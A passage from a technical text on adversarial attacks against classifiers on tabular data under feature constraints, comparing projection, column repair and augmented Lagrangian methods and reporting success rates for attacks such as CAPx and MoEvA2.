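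Projecting onto a linear relation alone is easy. Suppose a total must equal the sum of two parts, and an attack step adds 0.3 to the total but leaves both parts unchanged. The nearest consistent change adds 0.2 to the total and 0.1 to each part. Clipping one part's change to 0.05 afterwards, to keep it in range, breaks the relation again, so the projection has to handle the relation and the ranges together. A ratio is harder to project onto because the rows that satisfy it form a curved, nonconvex set.

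One can also repair a row by changing only the independent columns and recomputing the rest. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack, ConAML, that does this for linear relations. In the loan example, the repair restores a ratio of 0.385, which may undo the change that fooled the classifier. The recomputed value can also leave its valid range or push the perturbation over budget.

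Nishad and colleagues use penalties instead. They write each condition as gⱼ(x + δ) ≤ bⱼ, where gⱼ can be any differentiable function, and look for the smallest L2 perturbation that meets all conditions and causes an error. A plain quadratic penalty never fully enforces a binding condition. For instance, minimising ½δ² subject to δ ≥ 1 with the penalty (ρ/2)(1 − δ)² gives δ = ρ/(1 + ρ), which is always below 1.

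An augmented Lagrangian adds a linear term with its own weight, here λ(1 − δ), and raises λ by ρ(1 − δ) after each round. With ρ = 1 and λ starting at 0, the first three solutions are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The solutions approach 1 without a very large penalty, but a search that stops after finitely many rounds can still end up violating the constraint slightly. Nishad and colleagues also increase the penalty on conditions that remain violated, up to a cap. They count an attack as successful only if the row fools the classifier and meets every condition.

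The table gives success rates at an L2 budget of 0.4. CAPx is the paper's attack on individual rows, and MoEvA2 is an evolutionary search that also takes the conditions into account. In the longer runs, both attacks ran for 625 iterations instead of 300, and MoEvA2 also had a population ten times as large.

| Data | PGD | MoEvA2 | CAPx | MoEvA2, longer run | CAPx, longer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
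| Loans | 0.0% | 19.4% | 45.2% | 69.4% | 56.6% |
| Network traffic | 2.2% | 63.4% | 83.8% | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| Medical-device traffic | 12.6% | 95.2% | 97.8% | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| Water treatment | 32.8% | 89.0% | 91.2% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| Water distribution | 1.0% | 3.8% | 25.6% | 28.0% | 28.8% |

CAPx did better in the short runs. The larger evolutionary search caught up and clearly overtook it on loans, but took about six times the computing time per iteration.

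This version of PGD ignored the conditions, so its poor results are not evidence against projection. For the two water systems, the only condition was that x · c exceed its average by at most one standard deviation, a linear constraint that Nishad and colleagues had learned from normal data. This constraint defines a half-space, and projecting onto it only requires subtracting a multiple of c. A version of PGD with this projection would have been a natural competitor. The condition is also only a rough test of validity. If the values of x · c followed a normal distribution, about 16% of genuine rows would fail it.

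### Whether the final point is valid

Of these methods, only an exact projection onto the full allowed set guarantees a valid result up to numerical error, and only if it is the last operation.

| Last operation | What it guarantees | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto one constraint, then clipping | The pixel range | The budget, unless clipping cannot increase the perturbation's size |
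| Selecting patch positions and clipping pixel values | The patch budget and the pixel range | Nothing |
| Sampling edges from relaxed values | Binary choices | The number of flipped edges |
| Recomputing dependent columns | The relations used in the repair | Column ranges, budget and predicted class |
| A penalty or augmented Lagrangian step | Nothing | Every condition |

An evaluator can make any of these methods safe to report by checking the final results and discarding invalid ones. But discarding a nearly valid point counts as a failed attack even if a valid adversarial example lies close by, which makes the model look more robust. Wu and colleagues instead use a slower solver at the end of the attack to project the plan onto both the Wasserstein budget and the pixel range. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.1, the network's accuracy was 42.6% before this correction and 63.4%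 after it, so part of the attack's apparent success had come from images with impossible pixel values. Enforcing both constraints throughout the search might recover some of the lost success, but it would take more computation.

An attack can also use different methods for different constraints. Jia and colleagues keep the set with a fast projection as a hard constraint, even if it is nonconvex, and put the remaining conditions into an augmented Lagrangian. Their iterates always satisfy the first set and typically violate the others until the method converges. An attack on tabular data could similarly use hard thresholding to change at most k columns and penalise broken relations between columns. The limit k must then be large enough for related columns to change together. In the loan example with k = 1, changing the income, the debt or the ratio alone always makes the row inconsistent, so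 none of these columns can change.
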